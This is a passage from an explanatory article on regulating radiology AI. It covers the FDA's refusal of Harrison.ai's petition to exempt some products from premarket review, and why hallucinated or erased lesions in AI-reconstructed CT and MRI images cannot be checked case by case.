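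AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes an earlier proposal of this kind, from January 2021, to lift FDA review for broad classes of products, including software for detecting disease on lung CT.

Harrison.ai's main argument was about access. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's complaint that manufacturers often offer much narrower products in the United States than elsewhere because the American route is so burdensome. The company's blog post after the decision, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and describes patients whose chest X-rays wait overnight for a reader while software that assesses more than 100 findings at once is on sale abroad. This is a serious argument if the software works, because finding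 a disease late for lack of a tool harms a patient as surely as using a tool that misses it. The company also had an obvious commercial interest in fewer reviews.

Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, stressed that exempt products would still face audits, complaint handling and recalls. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes support from two other manufacturers, Lunit and Quibim. Lunit argued that making experienced companies repeat the process for every minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety. But another manufacturer, RevealDx, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely.

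One of the four factors the FDA considers before it exempts a device type depends on users. Changes in the device that could affect safety should be easy for users to detect, by looking or by routine testing, "before causing harm", or else should not materially increase the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. The petition asserted that such changes are "readily detected by users", meaning licensed radiologists who examine the accompanying images, or by routine testing. As Carey quotes it in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition's sentence does not include the words "before causing harm".

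### Will radiologists catch the errors?

The petition's claim depends on several premises, some much better than others. One is that a competent person looks at the images. Harrison.ai proposed to sell exempt products only to sites that have a training programme and users who can read the images unaided. The ACR strongly supported this safeguard and thought it a good idea for such software whatever the FDA decided.

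A human check also assumes that errors are visible. A radiologist can see some of them, such as a mark that sits on a rib and not on a nodule. The *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, an American think tank, therefore goes too far when it calls visual examination "obviously not relevant to these devices". The FDA's more precise answer, as Carey reports it, was that the patient's true disease state may be unknown when the reader uses the output, and that the reader may learn it only after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In screening mammography, a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false positive without a biopsy.

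The exemption rule, however, concerns changes in the device, and noticing that a new version has got worse is a different task from noticing one wrong output. In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans with 20 cancers, a fall in specificity from 90% to 80% would double false alarms from 98 to 196, and readers would probably complain within days. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the new version would flag 16 cancers instead of 18. A reader who found the two extra missed cancers unaided would have little reason to suspect a trend, and one who overlooked them would not know that anything had happened. The petition's claim is therefore plausible for a large rise in false alarms but weak for missed disease, which is usually the more dangerous fault.

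The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption partly for this reason. It warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings, delayed diagnoses or wrong triage while the software seems to run normally. It also rejected the idea that one product's clearance is grounds for trusting the next, because performance depends on the patients, the scanner and the disease. RSNA did not give a measured rate for how often radiologists overlook such failures, and neither did the FDA in its reported reasoning or Harrison.ai in its public case.

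Routine testing could reveal a loss of sensitivity that no single reader would notice. In its own comment, RSNA reported that many practices find AI performing worse than expected on their patients, which gives some support to this part of the petition. But testing costs money, and the American College of Radiology pointed out that practices receive no dedicated payment for it. Small and community practices in particular, it said, may be unable to verify a device independently, which would leave them relying on the manufacturer's assurances. The National Center for Health Research objected that too many patients could be harmed before the tests showed a problem.

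The last requirement is that someone hears about the errors readers catch. According to the ACR's comment, radiologists who disagree with the software about a finding rarely stop to report it to the FDA's database of device problems, and their workflow has no support for doing so. They write their own conclusion in the radiology report and move on. This may serve the patient well, but the manufacturer and other hospitals learn nothing from it. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 Government Accountability Office report, according to which the FDA itself had recognised that its market surveillance was inadequate.

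Despite these criticisms, the ACR did not oppose the petition outright, and it set out what the FDA should require if it granted the exemption, including public summaries of each device, audits and a national registry to compare performance between hospitals. The ACR gave its own registry as an example. It also wanted earlier clearances to count toward the exemption only for closely related products, so that a company with cleared detection software for chest X-rays could not use that clearance to skip review of software for chest CT. RSNA preferred to keep premarket review and to let hospitals as well as manufacturers report performance problems directly to the FDA.

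### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. The petition had drawn more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. According to Carey, the agency found that an earlier clearance does not prove that a manufacturer is proficient at developing a different product, and that the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance to specified future updates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant it.

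The FDA also disclosed that, over several years, it had put on hold every device it later cleared under one detection or diagnosis product code. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. This is evidence against the petition's assumption that a company with one clearance can be relied on to test its next product properly. Harrison.ai takes the holds as a sign that the FDA's evidence requirements need another look. The holds cannot settle whether the requirements are too strict, because a hold does not prove that a product would have harmed anyone.

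Harrison.ai has since used the argument about radiologists in a dispute over study design. Manufacturers of this kind of software often have to run studies in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without it. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* supports replacing these studies with tests of the software alone, on the grounds that clinicians "routinely verify" its recommendations. But a study with readers is one of the few ways to find out whether clinicians do this. The ACR made a similar suggestion for exempt devices, reasoning that qualified users already have the necessary expertise. That expertise meets the condition of competence, but a radiologist with plenty of it can still lack the time or independent evidence to catch a particular error.

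In refusing the exemption, the FDA judged that the presence of a radiologist cannot replace review before sale. This was not a measurement of how many errors radiologists catch, and the FDA did not need one because the petitioner had to justify the exemption. The refusal does not suggest that radiologists are useless as a safeguard, since all four device types still depend on them. It also does not cover software that changes the image itself. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared SubtleHD-CT, an image-processing product, six weeks later under a regulation that the petition did not cover.

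In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes to scale regulatory expectations to a device's clinical significance and level of autonomy. Neither factor measures how well a user can check the output.

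## Why no one can check a reconstruction case by case

The software in the Harrison.ai petition works on a finished image, whereas reconstruction software makes the image from scan data. A fast scan often collects too little data to determine the image, so the software has to fill in the rest, and no one can tell from the data whether it did so correctly.

### One set of readings, many images

Engineers describe a scan with a short equation:

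*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Here *x* is the true image, as a list of pixel values, and *y* is the list of readings the scanner records. *A* is the measurement process, which turns any image into the readings it would produce, and *n* is noise. In CT, *A* adds up how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along each line from the tube to a detector. In MRI, *A* is mainly a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine wave patterns. Reconstruction works back from *y* to *x*, which mathematicians call an inverse problem.

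The problem gets harder as the scanner collects less information. An MRI scanner collects its wave patterns line by line, and each line takes time, so skipping some lines, which is called undersampling, shortens the examination. At 4-fold acceleration the scanner collects about a quarter of the lines, and at 8-fold about an eighth. According to *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026), AI allows four- to tenfold acceleration in brain MRI. Low-dose CT usually takes a full set of readings but uses fewer X-rays, which makes *n* larger.

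Suppose an image has three pixels in a row, and the scanner takes only two readings. One is the sum of the left and middle pixels, and the other is the sum of the middle and right pixels. There is no noise, and both readings come out at 10:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 10

*x*₂ + *x*₃ = 10

A uniform image, (5, 5, 5), fits both readings. So does (2, 8, 2), which has a bright spot in the middle. Subtracting any amount *t* from each outer pixel and adding it to the middle one leaves both sums unchanged, so every image of the form (5 − *t*, 5 + *t*, 5 − *t*) fits exactly. The null space is the set of all changes to the image that leave the data unchanged. Here it consists of the multiples of (−1, 1, −1).

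Now suppose the patient does have the spot. Software trained on healthy patients, whose tissue is uniform here, will return (5, 5, 5), which leaves the spot out. If an engineer tested that result by applying *A* to it and comparing the outcome with the recorded readings, the two would match exactly, so the test would not reveal the error.

A third reading could tell the two images apart, because the two outer pixels add up to 10 in the uniform image and 4 in the image with the spot. However, a third reading takes time, and it would be of little use if noise often shifted it by 6 or more. For this reason, *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses a generalised null space, which also includes changes whose effect on the data is too faint to recover reliably.

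Real scans have the same problem on a much larger scale. An MRI slice of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixel values. A full recording of it with 16 coils contains 1,048,576 complex numbers, each of which gives the strength and timing of a wave. Even if the scanner skips most of the lines, the remaining numbers can outnumber the pixels, but they overlap a great deal because the coils all record the same body from slightly different positions. Conventional software uses the differences between coils to fill in some skipped lines. At high acceleration those differences are not enough, and the software needs an assumption about the patient.

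### What fills the gap

A prior is an assumption about what images of bodies look like. The software uses it to choose among the images that fit the data. Reconstruction methods differ mainly in how much they depend on a prior and where it comes from.

Filtered back projection, the standard method in CT for decades, has almost no prior. It filters the readings from each angle to counteract blurring, spreads them back across the picture along the paths the X-rays took, and adds up the results. Too few angles leave streaks in the picture, and too few X-rays make it grainy. The simplest MRI method is similar, since it sets the missing readings to zero and reverses the Fourier transform. In the three-pixel example, a method that puts nothing in the null space would return about (3.3, 6.7, 3.3). Everyone with those readings would get the same half-strength smudge, whether or not they had the spot.

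Compressed sensing adds a prior that somebody has written down as a formula. The software searches for the image with the lowest total of

mismatch with the data + λ × penalty

where the penalty measures how badly an image breaks the rule, and λ sets how much the rule counts against the data. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth areas with few edges. It is 0 for (5, 5, 5) and 12 for (2, 8, 2), so this method also erases the spot. A penalty on total brightness, which assumes that most of the picture is dark, would choose (0, 10, 0) and exaggerate it. Several of the iterative methods that hospitals have adopted for CT rest on related ideas.

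In learned reconstruction, the prior is implicit in the training images and the design of the network, rather than written down as a rule. For MRI, developers typically take complete scans, discard part of the data and adjust a neural network until its output is close to the original image. For CT, they use low-dose and high-dose data. A learned prior can be much richer than "bodies are mostly smooth", and it often works better. In simulations with adult brain images, the network that Bhadra and colleagues tested recovered fine structures that total variation smoothed away. Some designs also include data-consistency steps, which move the image closer to the measurements when it departs from them. These steps prevent many errors but do nothing in the null space, about which the measurements contain no information.

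A network can nearly erase a spot even when its training data include patients with spots. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with readings of 10 and 10 has the spot. A network trained to minimize its average squared error will return the average of the candidates, (4.97, 5.03, 4.97), for all 100, so the spot will be almost invisible in the image of the patient who has it.

Diffusion models, a kind of generative AI, avoid such averages. They start with random noise and remove it in steps until a realistic image emerges. For reconstruction, developers add constraints that keep the image close to the data. An ideal model of this kind would produce (5, 5, 5) in 99 runs out of 100 and (2, 8, 2) in the other, regardless of whether the patient has the spot. The patient with the spot would almost certainly get a crisp uniform image, and about one of the 99 others would get a crisp spot that isn't there.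 Ten runs for the same patient would all give the uniform image about 90% of the time, so agreement between runs is weak reassurance.

### Why looking at the image does not help

A radiologist who distrusts a reconstruction cannot check it by reading the raw data. In MRI, every number in those data depends on the whole slice, so no group of numbers corresponds to the liver or to a spot within it. The data have to be reconstructed again with another method before anyone can inspect them. If the scan was heavily undersampled, a conventional reconstruction will usually be too poor to show whether a small lesion is there, which is why the hospital used AI.

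Radiologists usually have no better image to compare a reconstruction with. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, show the kinds of error such a comparison can reveal. They work at the FDA but, like Delfino and colleagues, write in their own names. They reduced the resolution of abdominal CT images by a factor of four and had an experimental network restore it. In one image, a single continuous loop of bowel became two loops, and a plaque-like structure appeared that the patient did not have. Both looked like anatomy, and the errors became clear only beside the original, which the researchers had because they had made the poorer image from it. A hospital would not normally have a full-quality original, because if it did, it would not need the restored image.

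Bhadra and colleagues express the same limit mathematically. They divide a reconstruction into the part that the data determine and the part in the null space. For the first part, anyone with the data and a good model of the scanner can map where the image departs from what the data support. To map the errors in the null space, they would need to know the patient's true anatomy. In the three-pixel example, (5, 5, 5) and (2, 8, 2) have the same measurable part, (3.3, 6.7, 3.3), and differ only in the null space.

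MRI is a partial exception, because an examination usually includes several series of images of the same region, each with different settings. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated series had artefacts that the standard ones did not. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other series from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

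Iagaru and colleagues infer too much when they cite these figures to show that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. An artefact is any flaw in an image, and faster scanning can cause flaws without AI. The two patients' cases do show that a second view can expose a false finding, but this works best for a mark that catches the reader's eye. If the software has removed a lesion from one series, the reader may still see it on another, but nothing in the altered series would prompt them to look for it.

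### Good images with missing lesions

Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain image from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data that researchers use to develop and compare reconstruction methods. They then reconstructed the image from undersampled data with each of two methods, a conventional one and a U-Net, which is a common type of image-processing network. The lesion was visible in both reconstructions at 4-fold acceleration but in neither at 8-fold.

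The conventional 8-fold image was so poor that Delfino and colleagues thought a radiologist would probably recognise the problem and interpret it with caution. The AI image looked good enough for diagnosis, and its average pixel error was even lower than that of the conventional 4-fold image, which still showed the lesion. The conventional method also lost the lesion at 8-fold, so the AI did not cause the loss, but it removed the visible sign that data were missing. This is only one image with an artificial lesion, so it cannot show how often such losses occur.

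An error score can easily fail to register a lesion like this one because it averages over the whole image or scan, and most lesions are small. Mai and colleagues calculated the effect of erasing a 100 mm³ lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain that would fit in a cube less than 5 mm wide. Under their assumptions about the other errors in the image, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard quality score, would change by about 0.03 decibels. A developer comparing two versions of a network would ignore a difference that small.

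Reconstruction software can also add false signs of disease to an image. Delfino and colleagues cite a published case of a 30-year-old man who had an MRI of his right hip with contrast in the joint. On the images that neural networks reconstructed, the cartilage falsely appeared to be separating from the bone and to have widespread defects. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but it shows that a real examination can produce a false finding specific enough to be named in a radiology report.

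Liver metastases, tumours that have spread to the liver from elsewhere, are hard to see on CT because they differ little in brightness from the tissue around them. In a 2022 study that Delfino and colleagues describe, Jensen and colleagues compared standard-dose CT, reconstructed with filtered back projection, with reduced-dose CT, reconstructed with AI. Three readers gave the AI images a slightly higher average quality score, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the AI images had a better signal-to-noise ratio in the metastases. Yet the readers detected 159 of 161 lesions on the standard-dose images and only 136 on the reduced-dose AI images.

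The readers preferred the images on which they missed more tumours. However, the AI images differed from the others in both dose and reconstruction, so the study could not show which caused the 23 additional misses.

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad et al., 2025) separated the effect of dose from that of the reconstruction method. The researchers scanned 44 people with known liver metastases three times during a single injection of contrast, once at the standard dose and then at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan with both a conventional iterative method and TrueFidelity, GE's AI software for CT. Two radiologists, who did not know the dose or the method, searched the images for lesions. The table shows how many of the 348 lesions up to 20 mm across were found by at least one radiologist.

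| Dose | Conventional iterative reconstruction | AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 289 (83.0%) | 289 (83.0%) |
| About 54% | 222 (63.8%) | 227 (65.2%) |
| About 36% | 201 (57.8%) | 205 (58.9%) |

The method made no significant difference at any given dose, but radiologists found far fewer lesions at lower doses, especially small ones. Of the 233 lesions no larger than 10 mm, they found 185 on standard-dose conventional images, 128 on medium-dose AI images and 105 on low-dose AI images. Most of the loss in the earlier study therefore probably came from the lower dose, although the two studies used different conventional methods. The comparison between doses may somewhat favour the standard scans, because the radiologist who decided which lesions were real used those scans along with the patients' other imaging. This should not affect the comparison between methods at the same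 dose.

Other studies are more favourable to AI. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the benefit in its title. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in 47 patients, but it compared two AI methods with each other, not with conventional reconstruction. In *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, three radiologists detected ligament, meniscus and cartilage damage about as well on accelerated AI images as on conventional ones. Some injuries were rare, however, which made some estimates imprecise. One radiologist's sensitivity for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament was 100%, with a confidence interval of 40% to 100%.

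These results are consistent with the three-pixel example. A prior can help a great deal when the patient resembles the training data or the lesion leaves a clear trace in the measurements. But, as with ProFound AI's cancer scores, good average results do not show whether the method failed on a particular scan.

### Instability and hallucination

Concern about these failures goes back to the first years of learned reconstruction. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019; journal version 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six MRI and CT networks for instability, a large change in the output after a tiny change in the input. They used an algorithm to search for the small disturbance that would most damage each network's reconstruction. In several networks, disturbances barely visible in the original image produced severe artefacts. Established methods based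 on compressed sensing, used for comparison, remained stable.

The milder of these artefacts could be more dangerous than the severe ones. In a network called Deep MRI, a clinician would have immediately rejected the image produced by the largest disturbance, but the smallest disturbance, which was invisible to the eye, produced a wrong image that would have been hard to dismiss.

Antun and colleagues also added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the scans to test whether the networks would preserve small details absent from their training data. One CT network lost all of them. Deep MRI preserved them well, even though it was highly unstable against tiny disturbances. Three networks produced worse images when they received more data than in training, so a radiographer who slowed a scan down to improve the image could make it worse.

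The main weakness of this evidence is that an algorithm searched for the harmful disturbances. Ordinary noise is unlikely to match the worst case by chance, and Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show that the resulting artefacts are infrequent. Their results show that the networks could fail badly, but not that they would do so often in a hospital.

In reconstruction, a hallucination is plausible image structure that comes from the software's training and not from the patient, including healthy-looking tissue where the patient has a lesion. It can occur without any disturbance. The three-pixel software hallucinates when it returns (5, 5, 5) for a patient with the spot, although its readings are free of noise and its answer fits them perfectly.

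Bhadra and colleagues defined hallucination mathematically, based on errors in the null space, and tested the definition in a simplified simulation of MRI at 3-fold acceleration. They trained a U-Net on adult brain images and applied it to images of other adults and of children with epilepsy. On the adults, it hallucinated less than two methods that don't use training data. On the children, whose images came from different scanners, it created false structures and lost its advantage.

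Even a change in image settings can affect how often a network appears to hallucinate. Kc and colleagues trained one of their CT networks on images with a smooth texture, then tested it on smooth and sharp versions of a different patient's images. Their method, which compares small patches of the output with the original, flagged 451 of 12,032 patches as likely hallucinations in the smooth version and 787 in the sharp one.

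Newer networks still have this problem. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows one example from earlier research in which a reconstruction added a groove to the surface of the brain, and another in which a reconstruction erased the evidence of a torn meniscus in the knee. The paper calls detecting such errors an important open problem.

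Iagaru and colleagues prove that better training alone will not solve the problem. They consider software that returns only realistic images consistent with the data. Such software can wrongly add or remove a detail only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. They also derive a limit on the size of the error, which depends on the scanner and on which images are possible, not on the network. In the three-pixel example, if brightness cannot be negative, the middle pixel could be anything from 0 to 10, so no answer that fits the readings can be wrong by more than 10. The researchers also prove that, under fairly general conditions, any reasonably good method will get some small details wrong.

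They then looked for such details in fastMRI brain images at 8-fold acceleration, using a simplified single-coil model. They took blood vessels or a pineal cyst (a small sac of fluid near the centre of the brain) from one person's image, kept only the part that hardly affects the data, and added that part to another person's image. The combined images looked realistic. But when the researchers computed the measurements these images would produce and gave them to a U-Net, the added vessels and cyst were missing from the output, so the network would have left out the same anatomy if a patient really had it.

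Much of a larger mass, by contrast, showed up in the measurements, so software whose images must match those measurements could not have added the mass to a scan without one. This agrees with the liver results, where the lower dose affected lesions over 10 mm far less than smaller ones. However, the vessels and the cyst were chosen to be nearly invisible to the scanner, so the experiment shows that such losses can happen, but not how often.

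The same researchers tested a diffusion model on satellite pictures. The model sharpened each picture fourfold and could produce many versions from a single blurred input. In the test cases, all the versions they kept were consistent with the input, yet the versions could differ in their details and all be wrong about the true scene. The same mathematics applies to medical scans, although the error rate may be quite different.

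There is less evidence on diffusion models in medical imaging than the concern about them suggests. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and, working from titles, abstracts and index terms, linked 39% of those on generative models to hallucination. Only 11.3% recorded an assessment by readers. Both figures are minimums, because a study may report more in its text than in its abstract. Neither their review nor the other work described here estimates how often any method erases a lesion, so the rate in ordinary hospital use remains unknown.

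### Nobody checked conventional reconstruction either

A manufacturer could fairly object that no reconstruction method has ever met this standard, and that if a lack of case-by-case review disqualified AI reconstruction, it would also disqualify every CT and MRI scanner in use. Radiologists relied on filtered back projection for decades without comparing slices with the detector readings. Older methods can also be wrong about the patient. Total variation erases the spot in the three-pixel example just as the network does, and Kc and colleagues found hallucinations in real brain images they reconstructed with it. In the study by Njølstad and colleagues, radiologists found as many liver lesions with AI images as with the conventional method at the same dose.

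No one checks conventional reconstructions case by case either, but their failures are usually easier to see. When there is too little data, the image usually looks grainy, blurred or streaked, and Kc and colleagues note that medical professionals can often recognise such artefacts as imaging errors rather than part of the patient. A radiologist who sees them can repeat the scan, or state in the report that the images are too poor to exclude a small lesion. AI makes it harder for radiologists to judge how far to trust an image, because it can produce a clean one from poor data.

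The liver study shows that a less noisy image can reveal fewer lesions. Measured noise in the liver averaged 11.2 units on the standard-dose conventional images and 15.4 on the low-dose conventional images, where the increase was a visible sign that the scan had used less radiation. On the low-dose AI images, it averaged 8.8. A reader judging by noise would therefore have trusted the low-dose AI images most, although the radiologists found 84 fewer lesions on them than on the standard-dose conventional images.

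Conventional methods had begun to weaken this warning before AI was introduced. Iterative reconstruction also removes noise, and readers have described its images as "blotchy" or "plastic". AI therefore differs from the older methods in degree, and the difference is smallest where AI replaces a strong iterative method at an unchanged dose.

It is also unclear how much the warning helps in practice. The visible noise on the low-dose conventional images did not help the radiologists find lesions, since they found 201 on those and 205 on the cleaner AI images. Noise would be useful when a radiologist finds nothing, because it is a reason to think that a small metastasis may still be there, whereas a clean scan suggests that the liver is clear. A count of detected lesions cannot show whether radiologists draw that distinction, and Delfino and colleagues present their view that readers would recognise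 the 8-fold image as poor as a judgement, not an experimental result. Radiologists who know the dose, the acceleration and the reconstruction method can still allow for missing data, but they have to get that information from the scan's settings, because the image may no longer reveal it.

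## How reconstruction is controlled without case-by-case review

Nobody can compare each reconstruction with the patient's true anatomy, so people supervise the software at the system level. Developers test it before it goes on sale, the FDA reviews their evidence, and hospitals limit how much data the scanner may leave out. These controls depend first on how people judge whether an image is good.

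### Three ways to judge an image

Task-based assessment measures how well readers can perform a specific diagnostic task with the images. Researchers might ask several radiologists to find liver tumours on a set of scans, then compare their answers with a reference standard. This comes closest to what a patient needs from a scan, but it takes a lot of work because researchers must organise the readers and establish the correct answer for every case. Delfino and colleagues add that the result may hold only for the scanner settings and software version tested. Good results for liver tumours also do not guarantee good results for torn cartilage.

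Reader scores take less work because radiologists rate the overall quality of each image, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without having to find anything in it. But they may use the scale differently or value different things. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two neuroradiologists rated conventional and AI images of 25 patients' eye sockets. The AI images generally had sharper edges, but the more experienced reader preferred the conventional ones for detail inside the tissues.

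Numerical metrics don't require human readers. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the brightness of a region with its random variation. Root mean squared error (RMSE) compares an image with a reference image by squaring the difference at every pixel, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Developers often train networks to minimise this kind of error, so a low RMSE may show only that the training worked.

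An invented example shows how such a score can mislead. An image of 100 by 100 pixels shows tissue with a brightness of 100 and a four-pixel lesion with a brightness of 120. In a conventional reconstruction, noise makes every pixel too bright or too dark by 5, but the lesion is still visible. An AI reconstruction is off by only 2 in the ordinary tissue, but it gives the lesion a brightness of 100, so the lesion disappears and its four pixels are off by 20.

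Conventional: RMSE = √(5²) = 5

AI: RMSE = √((9,996 × 2² + 4 × 20²) / 10,000) ≈ 2.04

The AI image has less than half the error of the conventional one. If the network had kept the lesion, its score would have been 2.00, so losing the only abnormality in the picture worsened its score by 0.04. A task-based test in which readers looked for the lesion would have ranked the conventional image above the AI image.

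*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (2023) reports the same conflict in heart scans made with SPECT, a nuclear medicine technique that uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the heart muscle. The researchers ran a virtual clinical trial with simulated patients, so they knew who had a defect. A denoising network made low-dose images match the reference images much more closely, but it did not make defects easier to detect at any low dose tested, and it often made them harder to detect.

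Most published evidence on commercial MRI products relies on the less demanding methods. *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller, 2025) reviewed 93 studies of products that speed up scans. Of these, 87 included reader scores and 84 measured signal or contrast relative to noise over a large region. Only 27 clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions, and for another 37 this was unclear. Most of the studies did assess diagnostic performance in some form, which tests lesion detection indirectly. But manufacturers supplied the studies on request, so the sample may well make the products look better than they are.

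### What the FDA asks for

Laboratory tests and overall quality judgements support a general indication. In its guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and digital X-ray devices, the FDA also requests sample clinical images to show that the system can produce images good enough for diagnosis. These samples do not show how often the system fails.

Delfino and colleagues give three reasons why the FDA does not usually require accuracy figures for each task. The agency tries to ask for consistent evidence from products of the same type while allowing for new technology. It also has to avoid unnecessary burdens on manufacturers, such as a clinical study for every possible use. Finally, it accepts that quantitative measurements may sometimes replace clinical testing.

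The argument about burden is the strongest, since a whole-body scanner has too many uses for anyone to run a reader study for each. Consistency is a weaker reason, because the effects of collecting too little data are less visible in AI images than in conventional ones. The reliance on measurements is hard to reconcile with Delfino and colleagues' own example, in which the image without the lesion had the better RMSE. They recognise the problem and call for new metrics validated as substitutes for clinical tasks.

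Until such metrics exist, a hospital cannot assume that anyone has tested its reconstruction software for the disease it wants to detect. A manufacturer has limited commercial reason to seek a task-specific indication if a general one already lets it sell to the same hospitals.

After a sale, manufacturers must also monitor for adverse events, report corrections and removals, and recall products that do not conform to requirements. The FDA can order further surveillance of a class II or III device on several grounds, including that its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. These duties work well for a scanner that breaks down. But if software removes a tumour from an image and the tumour is found a year later, doctors may well blame the person who read the scan or assume that the tumour grew quickly, rather than suspect the software.

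### Technical safeguards

The most direct safeguard is the data-consistency step. The software calculates the readings that the network's image would have produced, adjusts the image to bring them closer to the real readings, and usually repeats this several times. In the three-pixel example, a network might output (5, 6, 5), whose neighbouring pairs add up to 11 instead of 10, so the software would correct the image to about (4.7, 5.3, 4.7). It would not change (5, 5, 5) even if the patient had the spot, because that error lies in the null space.

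This check needs the raw data, so software that processes finished images generally cannot perform it. The check also cannot require an exact match, because the readings contain noise that would then reappear in the image. Haller notes that manufacturers disclose little about how their products work, so a hospital may not know whether its software includes the check.

Uncertainty maps show where the software's answer varies. One way to make such a map is to run a generative network many times on the same data and measure the spread at each pixel. If 1 in 100 patients with the same three-pixel readings has the spot, an ideal network's runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 at the middle pixel. Every patient with those readings would get the same map. For the patient who has the spot, the map would indicate an error of about 0.3, but a typical run would be wrong by 3.

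An uncertainty map shows the reader which pixels are partly guesswork, which an ordinary image does not. It takes computing time and gives the radiologist another picture to interpret. It also depends on the same training as the image, so when a patient does not resemble the training data, the map may show little variation even where the image is wrong.

Medical physicists, who test scanners for hospitals, can use phantoms with lesions of known size and contrast. They scan the phantom, count the visible lesions, and repeat the test after a software update to see whether the new version loses any that the old one showed. This takes staff and scanner time. A phantom is also much simpler than a patient. A network trained on human anatomy may reproduce a plastic disc more or less accurately than a real tumour, and a phantom with a smooth background gives an advantage to software that smooths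 images.

A hospital can also limit how much data the software has to fill in, though this means a longer scan, or a higher dose in CT. Commercial MRI tools typically speed up scans two to four times, and Haller thinks hallucinations are probably rare at those speeds. The right limit depends on the lesion. In one series of brain images that Haller reproduces, abnormalities largely remained visible until acceleration exceeded 24-fold, whereas the simulated lesion that Delfino and colleagues added had disappeared by 8-fold. In another of Haller's examples, several small white-matter lesions became harder to see at about fivefold acceleration with a commercial product.

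The acceleration factor can also obscure which measurements the scanner skipped. Scanners often measure the same lines several times and average the results to reduce noise. Two "threefold" scans can take about the same time but carry different risks, because one may skip the repeats, which leaves more noise, while the other skips two-thirds of the lines, which enlarges the null space.

Keeping a conventional reconstruction alongside the AI image lets the reader compare the two. This is easy with software that processes finished images, because the originals still exist. According to Haller, users often can't access the input to software built into the scanner. This restriction seems to be a design choice in at least some products, since a GE scanner in one recent knee study automatically produced both versions from the same data.

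The second version gives radiologists more images to store and review. It also comes from the same shortened scan, so it may lack the lesion too, as in Delfino and colleagues' 8-fold example. Its poor quality may at least make a reader cautious. A slower scan would be a better comparison, but it would use up the time the hospital bought the AI to save.

Labels are the simplest safeguard. A label in the image file or on the picture itself can show that AI processed the image, along with the software version, strength setting and acceleration factor. Delfino and colleagues consider it essential for readers to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image. But a label does not show which images are faulty, and if nearly every scan carries one, readers will probably stop noticing it.

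Labels may be more useful for measurements. Haller cites a study of patients with multiple sclerosis in which software measured the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, as 4% larger and the whole brain as 0.9% smaller on AI-accelerated scans than on standard ones. A healthy adult loses roughly 1% of brain volume a year, so a doctor who compared an old standard scan with a new AI scan could mistake a change of software for a year of shrinkage. With a label, the doctor could at least see why the measurements differed.

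### Where AI images have matched standard ones

The best-known evidence that AI reconstruction can preserve diagnostic accuracy comes from fastMRI, the project behind the public MRI data. Its researchers tested whether AI images of the knee were interchangeable with standard ones, meaning that radiologists would not disagree much more often if some of them read the AI version. For example, if two radiologists disagree on 10% of knees when both read standard images and on 12% when one reads AI images, the AI images have added two percentage points of disagreement.

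Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, discarded part of the data from 108 patients' scans to simulate an examination 1.88 times as fast as their usual one, then used AI to reconstruct the images. Six readers checked the AI and standard images for damage inside the joint. Swapping one kind of image for the other would have produced conflicting opinions no more than 4% of the time for any feature, and all six readers preferred the AI images.

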